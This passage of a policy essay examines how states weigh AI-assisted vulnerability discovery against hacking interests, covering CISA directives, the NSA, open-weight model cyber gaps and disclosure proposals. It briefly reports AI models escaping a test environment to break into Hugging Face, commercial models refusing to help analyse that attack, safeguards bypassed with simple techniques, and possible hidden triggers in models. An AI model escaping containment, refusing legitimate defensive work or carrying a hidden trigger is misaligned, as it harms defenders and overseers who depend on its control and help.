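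The clearest result came from CISA, which issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10. That was only eight days after the order, so the agency had probably started drafting it earlier. According to Inside Privacy, CISA linked the directive to the growing number of flaws that AI reveals and the shrinking time available to fix them.

Federal agencies must now judge each flaw by four criteria. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, lists them as public exposure, known exploitation, how easily an attack can be automated, and technical impact. CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether intruders have already got in. In return, CISA (2026) lets agencies fix less dangerous flaws later. Because the three-day deadline requires known exploitation, it does not apply to most flaws that AI models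 find first, and neither does Europe's reporting duty.

Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the deadlines, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. That period ends on December 7, when FedRAMP's matching rules also become mandatory. CISA was already demanding quick work on Tuesday, October 27, when it gave agencies until Thursday to address flaws that attackers were exploiting in PHP, a language many websites use (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

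The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), also from June, is the main public document on classified and military systems. It re-established the committee named in section 2(a) and confirmed the NSA's director as National Manager for these systems, with power to issue emergency directives to other agencies. Agencies must inventory these systems every year and follow the committee's rules. The memorandum does not mention the June order, so the two may have had separate origins. The memorandum also forbids implementing it in any way that would impede military or intelligence activities. This clause may be routine, but it gives operations priority over defence if the two conflict.

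Help for organisations outside the federal government is the weakest part. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell how agencies would fund extra tools and services for states and local authorities. In November, CISA was not on the White House's new AI task force. Experts warned that the task force could therefore struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

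### The Mythos test on classified systems

The government also had a more alarming reason to harden its systems. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

A US official gave a narrower account 12 days later. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies had tested the model with Anthropic through Project Glasswing. The official confirmed that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

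The two accounts describe very different levels of danger, since a classified network may have other protections that stop an attacker from using a flaw. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the government was testing its own defences and that there was no sign of an outside breach. Public evidence is also limited because Warner was repeating what Rudd had reportedly said, the official was anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) with a summary line that quoted Warner's words as if Rudd had said them in public.

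The official's version is safer to rely on because it specifies what the model did. But even that version gives the NSA a strong reason to want repairs. The agency is responsible for protecting these systems, and a rival with a similar model could look for the same weaknesses if it got inside. The test does not show whether the flaws were in ordinary commercial products or in government-only software. If they were in commercial products, a full repair would mean telling the maker, and foreign targets would eventually get the patch too. The NSA could fix flaws in government-only software without losing any access abroad.

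### Why agencies of one government disagree

Agencies judge a repair by how it affects their own work. In April, while the Pentagon was trying to cut ties with Anthropic, civilian departments were asking for Mythos. An official explained the difference to Axios: the Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid, "So you want Anthropic" (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). The Treasury has a similar interest in protecting banks.

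Officials also see the losses from hardened software more easily than the benefits. When the NSA loses a way into a foreign ministry, the people who used it notice at once and can name the reports they will no longer get. When a patch prevents a ransomware attack on a small hospital, nobody knows which hospital it saved. Hacking agencies therefore tend to bring more concrete examples to meetings, though secrecy prevents them from using those examples in public.

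One agency can also want both hardened software and exploitable flaws. The FBI buys exploits for locked phones, but in September its officials urged organisations to patch continuously according to risk, instead of every three months (Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). The bureau needs a few flaws in a few kinds of phone, whereas the criminals it investigates use thousands of flaws in office servers. It can therefore gain from hardening most software while still hoping that phone makers miss some flaws.

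### Attack and defence under one roof

The NSA has a permanent interest in both hacking and secure software. In his 2026 statement to Congress for U.S. Cyber Command, Rudd described the NSA as an intelligence agency, a combat support agency, and the overseer of security for vital national systems. He argued that having one commander for the NSA and Cyber Command strengthens both.

Governments have practical reasons to combine attack and defence in one agency. Both need nearly the same skills, which few people have, and spies who read foreign hackers' plans can warn the intended targets. But software makers may hesitate to report flaws in their products to an agency that could exploit them, and outsiders cannot see how the agency settles disputes between its two sides. The NSA pursued both aims in a single product, the DES cipher, when it strengthened the design but asked for a shorter key,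 which is easier to break.

In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama proposed that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command, and that the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, become a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also recommended that the government normally get zero-days fixed and use them only briefly, in rare cases, for important intelligence. Obama kept a single leader for the NSA and Cyber Command.

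In 2016 the NSA merged its spying and defensive directorates into one operations directorate, arguing that their work had become too similar to keep apart. It partly reversed this in 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head. A few months later the agency took public credit for reporting the Windows certificate flaw. One case cannot prove that the new structure caused the disclosure, but a directorate that has to win the trust of software companies has more reason to seek public credit for reporting flaws.

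Britain took a middle course in 2016, when it created the National Cyber Security Centre as a public-facing body for GCHQ's defensive work but kept it inside GCHQ. Germany and France keep their main civilian cyber defence agencies outside their foreign intelligence services. But this formal separation has limits. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security answers to the interior ministry, which also oversees the federal police, and in 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published documents suggesting that the office had helped develop police spyware.

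The United States has tried both combined and separate agencies, since CISA is fully separate from the NSA. Independence has not given CISA much power. It was still waiting for access to Mythos weeks after the NSA had the model, while Britain's combined agency reported the valuable BlueKeep flaw to Microsoft. Separation makes disagreement visible, but a defensive agency also needs money, technical staff and a vote in the equities review.

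### Spending on offence and defence

Budgets from 2025 and 2026 support the view that the US government favours hacking, but less clearly than the totals suggest.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026, as requested |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon cyber activities | $14.5 billion (requested) | $15.1 billion |
| CISA's budget | About $2.9 billion | About $2.4 billion |
| CISA's positions | 3,732 | 2,649 |

In July 2025, while the administration was seeking a $495 million cut at CISA, Congress passed a law that included $1 billion over about four years for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific. The proposed one-year cut was roughly twice the new offensive funding's yearly average.

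The Pentagon's total is a poor measure of offence, though, because about half of the 2025 request was for protecting the military's own networks. Cyber Command's original force of about 6,200 people was similarly mixed. Of its 133 teams, 68 were defensive, 27 were combat teams, 25 supported other teams, and 13 worked against foreign hackers who threatened the country.

Much of the spending on offence is secret. The intelligence agencies asked for about $115 billion for 2026, but the government does not publish the NSA's share, let alone how much of it pays for hacking. One of the few published figures dates from 2013, when The Washington Post reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had set aside $25.1 million that year to buy software vulnerabilities, about three times the prize money for the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge.

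Even complete spending figures would not show that a government opposes hardening. Defence costs more than attack for the same level of skill, because a defender has to protect every machine and an attacker needs only one. Private companies also pay for most defence. The White House justified the CISA cut by accusing the agency of censorship over its work on election misinformation, which has nothing to do with keeping flaws open, though the effect on a hospital waiting for help is the same.

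### When a state gains more than it loses

A state that hardens widely used software loses some access to other countries' computers and protects some of its own. Let V be the yearly value of what it could gain by breaking in through that software, and L the yearly damage its rivals could do the same way. Let *p* be the chance that the state has a working flaw when it needs one, and *q* the chance that its rivals do. If hardening reduces both chances by the same proportion, the state gains overall when

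*q* × L > *p* × V.

Suppose V is $2 billion, L is $10 billion and *p* is 80%, all invented numbers. The state then gains from hardening if *q* exceeds 16%. If its rivals are as capable as it is, *q* equals *p*, the two cancel out, and the state gains whenever L is greater than V. The amount of hardening affects the size of the gain or loss, but not whether the state gains or loses.

The more a state depends on software, the more it stands to lose from attacks on it (L). The United States runs its banks, hospitals and armed forces on the same commercial products as everyone else, so it has a great deal to lose. North Korea has few networks worth attacking and earns money by stealing from foreign banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, so it would lose more from hardening than it gained. The value of being able to hack the software (V) also falls if rivals stop using it. China has been replacing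 American programs in government offices, and the more it does so, the less access the NSA loses when Microsoft fixes a bug.

Exposed infrastructure raises L too, but it also makes hardening less effective. Hackers attacked American water companies in the summer of 2026, and government auditors found that federal agencies had not taken required steps to protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps (Starks 2026, *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). If a water company takes a year to install a patch that a foreign ministry installs in a week, the NSA loses access to the ministry long before the water company is safe. The government can close that gap by helping the water company patch faster, which is one reason the cuts at CISA matter.

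AI has the greatest effect on *q*. A state that believes its search tools are far ahead can set *q* low and keep the flaws it finds. More than 100 security experts and executives challenged that belief in June, in a letter asking the government to lift its controls on Anthropic's models. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that they described the Mythos models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said many signers regularly used other models for security work. If they are right, *q* is already close to *p* for any serious rival, and a country as dependent on software as the United States should want most of these flaws fixed.

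The formula treats the state as one decision-maker, but the NSA bears only part of L, so it could oppose a repair that would benefit the country overall. The energy secretary could make the opposite mistake and demand a repair that deprives the country of valuable intelligence. A president who wants these decisions to reflect the whole country's interests has to make someone responsible for both V and L.

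## What state interests imply for developing defensive AI first

A country that depends on the software its spies break into has good reason to repair it, but its agencies may still want the repair tools before anyone else. This is a problem for differential development, the strategy of developing protective technologies before harmful ones, because it works only if defenders get a real lead over attackers. A government can shorten that lead by getting the tools early, even if it doesn't oppose repairs.

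### Where the strategy comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential development in a 2002 paper on existential risks and returned to it in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought that if research continues, people will eventually build most of the important technologies that are possible, so trying to stop a dangerous one forever will probably fail. But people can often change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus is far more useful if it is ready before the virus appears than if it is ready a year afterward.

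In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and other research funders. They describe safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it does; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. In AI hardening, the filter on Claude Fable 5 is a safety technology, a patch is a defensive technology, and Rust is a substitute for C.

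Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also warned in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that a central body that decides who gets protection could abuse that power. Buterin therefore prefers defences that people can use without anyone's permission. An open-source scanner meets this standard, but Project Glasswing doesn't because one company chooses who can use its model.

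Glasswing and OpenAI's tiered programme for vetted defenders are both examples of differential access. OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Both companies expect attackers to get similar models soon. The case for giving defenders access first is that a repaired flaw normally stays repaired, so the work they do during their lead remains useful after it ends.

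### The assumption about governments

The argument for developing defensive AI first assumes that governments will support the spread of defensive tools, or at least permit it. The American government has both helped and hindered that spread. It paid for repair systems and had the winners give them away. But in 2026 its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users for 18 days, and its June order lets the NSA study new models before outside defenders get them.

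Suppose defenders would otherwise have a strong model six months before attackers have something similar. A 30-day government review that delayed defenders' access would remove a sixth of that lead, and an 18-day shutdown would remove another tenth. The loss would be smaller if the attackers' suppliers learn from the new model after its release, for example by training on its answers, because a delay would hold them back too. The loss from a review could also be zero, because the June order lets companies give the government early access without postponing a planned release.

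Differential development can therefore work even if a government wants the tools first, provided it doesn't make most defenders wait long. A short wait is much less likely for the defenders a hacking agency would most like to delay, such as a foreign ministry or a company that makes the ministry's software. They may get the tools months late even if their own government supports hardening.

### Four routes to harder software

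Defenders can also choose methods that are harder for a state to obstruct. The table compares four of them by how exposed they are to different kinds of state pressure and how much they help attackers. The ratings are rough judgements based on the history of each kind of pressure.

| | Hosted AI scanning | Open-weight scanners | Memory-safe rewriting | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
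| Exposure to access control | High | Low after release | Medium | Medium |
| Exposure to reporting rules | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Exposure to secret weakening | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Exposure to mandated access | High | High | High | High |
| Help to attackers | Medium | High | Low | Low |

In hosted scanning, the model runs on its maker's computers, as Mythos Preview does. A government can cut off users by sending the company one letter. It can also order someone to report each flaw the model finds. Hosted scanning helps attackers less than a downloadable model does, because the company can block requests and close accounts.

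The same filters can block defenders in an emergency. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that commercial models then refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

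Anyone can run an open-weight model privately, so neither its maker nor a government sees which flaws it finds. A company covered by China's two-day rule must still report flaws in its own products, but officials cannot get a list from the model's supplier. The model could contain a hidden trigger that makes it miss certain flaws. Users can test it as often as they like and compare it with other models, but they cannot find such a trigger by reading its parameters. Attackers can experiment just as freely, and nobody can cut off their access.

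Rewriting a program in Rust requires a strong model only until the work is done, so a government that later restricts the model cannot undo the rewrite. Reporting rules hardly affect rewrites either. An attacker learns little from comparing the old and new versions, since almost every line has changed. The main risk is that a sabotaged model could insert a logic bug, which reviewers would have to find in a whole new program instead of a short patch.

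Machine-checked proofs share these advantages and are harder to sabotage, because an attacker would have to tamper with the statement to be proved or with its assumptions. Trying to prove code correct can still reveal flaws to report. An attempt to prove that FreeBSD's file server never copied more data than its buffer could hold would have failed and exposed the overflow.

None of these methods can remove an opening that the law requires, which is why all four are highly exposed to mandated access.

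Rewriting and proof look best on this comparison but are the least mature, and scanning can repair far more software this year. Defenders with access to a strong hosted model should therefore use it to produce patches and other work that will remain useful if they lose access. The June shutdown stopped new scans but left existing patches in place. IAPS proposes that the US National Science Foundation pay universities to find flaws in open-source software, and suggests that the grants could also support rewriting it in safer languages.

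### How far behind open-weight models are

If anyone can download a good scanner, a government may have little power left to limit who can repair their code. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) states this view in its title. Whether the view is right depends on how close the downloadable models are to the best ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by finding an older closed model that scored about the same as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The gap was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to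 ten months through most of 2025.

NIST also matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined index of cyber tests and found a slightly longer gap for the newer GLM-5.3. Two months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held.

| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Similar closed model | Gap |
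|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, combined index | The best of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | AISI, three new networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

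The estimates agree fairly well, but a small gap in months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. In another evaluation, Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same company as K3.1 Pro, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. The strongest American models averaged 28.5, according to NIST. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. But AISI did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

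Anthropic thinks GLM-5.3 has already ended the lead that Glasswing gave defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is closer to the models that came before Mythos Preview. A model can be better at some parts of hacking than others, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, specifically trained it to find flaws. Anthropic sells a competing product, but independent tests on Firefox confirm that GLM-5.3 can carry out serious attacks.

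### Whether open release defeats state resistance

Open-weight models give defenders access that an export order cannot remove. They are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders cannot safely rely on a few companies for access and need models they can inspect. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar case when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams.

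However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks and first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. In October its rival Moonshot went further and reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so it kept much of its hacking ability.

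No public evidence shows that the Chinese government ordered either step, but it could order something similar. A government cannot recall a model after its release, but it can block the release of later ones. According to Aspen Digital, six of the seven best open-weight models in early July were Chinese, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on such models. The supply of free scanners therefore depends heavily on China allowing their release and on other governments allowing their use.

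The gap of four to seven months also matters because a foreign ministry that scans its software with an open-weight model will miss flaws that a newer closed model can find, and the NSA may have the newer one. Open release limits how long a state can keep that advantage but doesn't eliminate it. It also does little about reporting duties and nothing about mandated access. The claim therefore holds for rationing, after a delay, but not for the other ways a state can resist.

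### Fast attackers and slow patches

Open release also helps attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but had not yet shipped to users. The model had up to 48 hours to work out what each fix was for and build an attack.

The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A victim only had to open a web page, which then read a file from the computer and sent it to the attacker. The flaw revealed by the published fix was not enough alone to break the most recent versions, so the model combined it with an undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Developing the experiment cost over $100,000, and a similar amount spent on Chrome produced no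 successful attack.

To protect people who are slow to update, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). That precaution is much weaker when a model can work out the flaw from the corrected code. Keeping the source code private may not help for long either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model turned eight of them into complete attacks.

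Firefox now ships updates every week. If an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit, even people who install each update immediately could be exposed for five days. Organisations are much slower. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43.

Safeguards are unlikely to close this gap. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from help with many parts of an operation at once, such as breaking in, staying hidden and moving between machines. A model that runs on a criminal's own computer can help with all of these without anyone watching.

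In October, there was a run of severe flaws in widely used software that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treated it as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise, but also thought the strain on emergency teams looked like a sign that the system was working. The flaws became public because people were finding and fixing them, so security may not have worsened that month despite the bad news.

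For now, open-weight models probably help fast attackers more than slow defenders, although Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance. A software company that can test and ship a patch in a day may gain from these models, but a hospital that takes six weeks to install one probably loses unless it gets help with patching. This is the best argument for giving defenders a head start with closed models, and for judging that head start by how many patches people have installed when it ends.

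### Disclosure deadlines and clearinghouse rules

Some proposals would limit how long a government can keep a flaw to itself. The simplest is a fixed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, normally gives a software maker 90 days before publishing the details. A law could likewise require agencies to report each flaw to the software's maker within 90 days, with no renewals. This would go further than reforming the equities review.

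Agencies would object that some operations need more time and that a rigid rule would treat a minor flaw the same as an irreplaceable one. They could also use a flaw for 89 days, until just before the deadline, and then find another. The deadline would still protect the public from long-held flaws like the one behind EternalBlue, and if AI makes replacements easy to find, agencies would lose less by complying than they once would have.

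A deadline for publishing a flaw's details is riskier than one for telling the software's maker about it. Several open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not design fixes quickly enough. By Anthropic's published figures, maintainers patched at most about 100 of its reported flaws a month between May and November. About 4,500 reports were still waiting, which would take more than three years to clear at that pace. If Anthropic published everything after 90 days, attackers would get details of thousands of unpatched flaws.

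Companies that report flaws to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, have no specific promise that the NSA will not exploit those flaws. A ban on offensive use of clearinghouse data would give them one, but it would be hard to enforce, because an agency with a good model could find the same flaw itself or pretend that it had. The clearinghouse could make cheating harder by logging everyone who opens a report. Agencies could also deposit a dated digital fingerprint of each flaw they already hold, to prove later that they had it before the report arrived.

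Another objection is that a complete ban might stop defenders from learning who is behind an attack, if that required breaking into the attacker's server through the same flaw. The rule could allow this with a judge's permission. A narrow exception would reduce companies' confidence somewhat, but less than having no rule at all would.

### Access for defenders and a wider choice of suppliers

Export rules could protect defenders by giving them a standing exemption. The 2017 change to the Wassenaar controls, which exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose flaws, is a partial precedent. A similar exemption for AI would have to cover use of the model, so that a maintainer in Prague or a security team in Toronto could keep searching for flaws if the United States restricted everyone else's access.

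Governments would worry that criminals and foreign spies would pose as maintainers or steal a real maintainer's account. Companies can reduce this risk by checking identities and limiting approved users to code they are responsible for. But an exemption only permits a company to serve maintainers. It doesn't require the company to do so or fund their access, and IAPS notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. Governments could pay for access, starting with the industrial equipment makers that the first Glasswing group appeared to leave out. IAPS wants national laboratories to help run a version of Glasswing for these manufacturers.

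An independent civilian agency could decide which defenders qualify. NIST's published evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that a civilian office can at least test a model's hacking skills competently, though the usual objection is that such offices lack the NSA's secret knowledge and skilled staff. CISA, a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security, is separate from the NSA but still had to wait for Mythos Preview. A new agency would need a legal right to early access and enough people to use it.

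Buying AI models from several countries would protect defenders if one government cut them off, and would make secretly sabotaging any one model less useful. But the best open-weight models come mostly from China and the best closed ones from America, so a defender elsewhere may have only two governments to choose between. Some buyers also fear censorship or hidden weaknesses in Chinese models. Running a model on their own computers keeps users' data private, but the model could still have been deliberately built to miss certain flaws, so they would need to check its results with an unrelated tool.

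### Comparing secret stocks without revealing them

Governments could also reduce the stocks they already have. Two states that secretly hold the same flaw have a shared interest in fixing it, but neither can safely ask the other. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRUST*, designed a system that would tell them about the overlap without showing either of them the rest of the other's collection. It works roughly as follows:

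1. Each state describes its flaws in a standard form that gives the type of error, the affected product and the name of the faulty function. A hash function turns each description into a fixed-length code.
2. The state adds random dummy codes so that nobody can tell how many flaws it has. It also attaches two secret labels to every code, one meaning "shared" and the other "not shared".
3. The states' computers compare all the codes through multi-party computation, a method that lets them calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data.
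4. The system releases one label for each code. Everyone can see the labels, but only the state that supplied them knows what they mean.

Suppose state A holds flaws 1, 2 and 3, state B holds 3 and 4, and state C holds 5. A and B each learn that someone else has flaw 3, but not who. C learns only that nobody shares its flaw. If only two states take part, each knows that the other holds any shared flaw.

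An earlier prototype stored the codes on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter. Reinhold and colleagues found that a state could copy the record, generate codes for every plausible flaw and look for matches without anyone noticing. The newer design prevents this by requiring the states to run each comparison together, but this also means that no comparison can happen unless they cooperate.

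Speed should not be a problem. Reinhold and colleagues estimated that five states with up to 500 entries each would need about 31 minutes. Fifteen states with 1,000 entries each would need just over eight hours, which is fast enough for a weekly check.

The game that Moore and colleagues analysed helps explain why states might cooperate, because two states that hold the same flaw both gain if one of them gets it fixed. ExTRUST would identify these shared flaws. But the game leaves out third countries. For example, the United States and China might both want to keep a flaw that lets them spy on India.

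States could also cheat by leaving out their best flaws, or by entering guesses about a product to learn whether a rival had found a way into it, since nothing in the system distinguishes a guess from a real flaw. Several states could collude. Honest states might miss matches because two analysts described the same flaw differently, though Reinhold and colleagues consider this more tolerable than a false match, which could lead a state to give up a flaw nobody else had.

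A more serious danger is that a state that learns of a match might use the flaw at once, before the other state can disclose it. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring states to report matches to the software's maker within a day or two, but nobody could check that a state had not used the flaw before reporting it.

AI could make ExTRUST more useful for a while, because agencies that search with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws. It would become less useful if agencies stopped stockpiling flaws and found new ones as needed. ExTRUST also requires rivals to agree, whereas an AI company can find and fix the same flaw without anyone's permission. ExTRUST is therefore better suited to old equipment and obscure products that outside defenders rarely scan.

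### Why a state might keep some ability to hack

Few of these proposals would end state hacking, and there are good reasons not to end it. In 2022, for example, the FBI secretly got into the network of the Hive ransomware gang and passed decryption keys to its victims. The Justice Department estimated that this saved the victims $130 million in ransom payments.

Hacking can replace a more violent act. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges without a bombing raid. It is hard to know whether the alternative in these cases was war, and an easy, deniable attack may tempt leaders who would otherwise have done nothing. But a president is worse off without an option between a diplomatic protest and a missile strike.

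The need for intelligence on hostile AI programmes may become the strongest reason to keep some access. Governments would want to know early if a rival were training a model to attack power grids, or secretly breaking an agreement to limit such work. Without reliable information, they might assume the worst and speed up their own programmes. Analysts can use satellite images to count data centres and estimate their power use, but not to find out what a model is being trained to do.

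Spying of this kind could spread the capability that governments were worried about, because an intruder who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to steal its model. The laboratory cannot easily tell a spy from a saboteur, so it may treat any break-in as the start of an attack. A government that left flaws unfixed to watch foreign laboratories would also make it easier to steal dangerous models from its own.

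The best case for offensive capability therefore supports keeping only a few narrow tools. A flaw in a missile control system that only one army uses can stay secret at little risk to anyone else. Keeping flaws secret to spy on foreign AI laboratories is riskier, because the laboratories probably use much of the same server software as hospitals and banks. For those targets, agencies would do better to let the flaws be fixed and rely on informants, stolen passwords and negotiated inspections.
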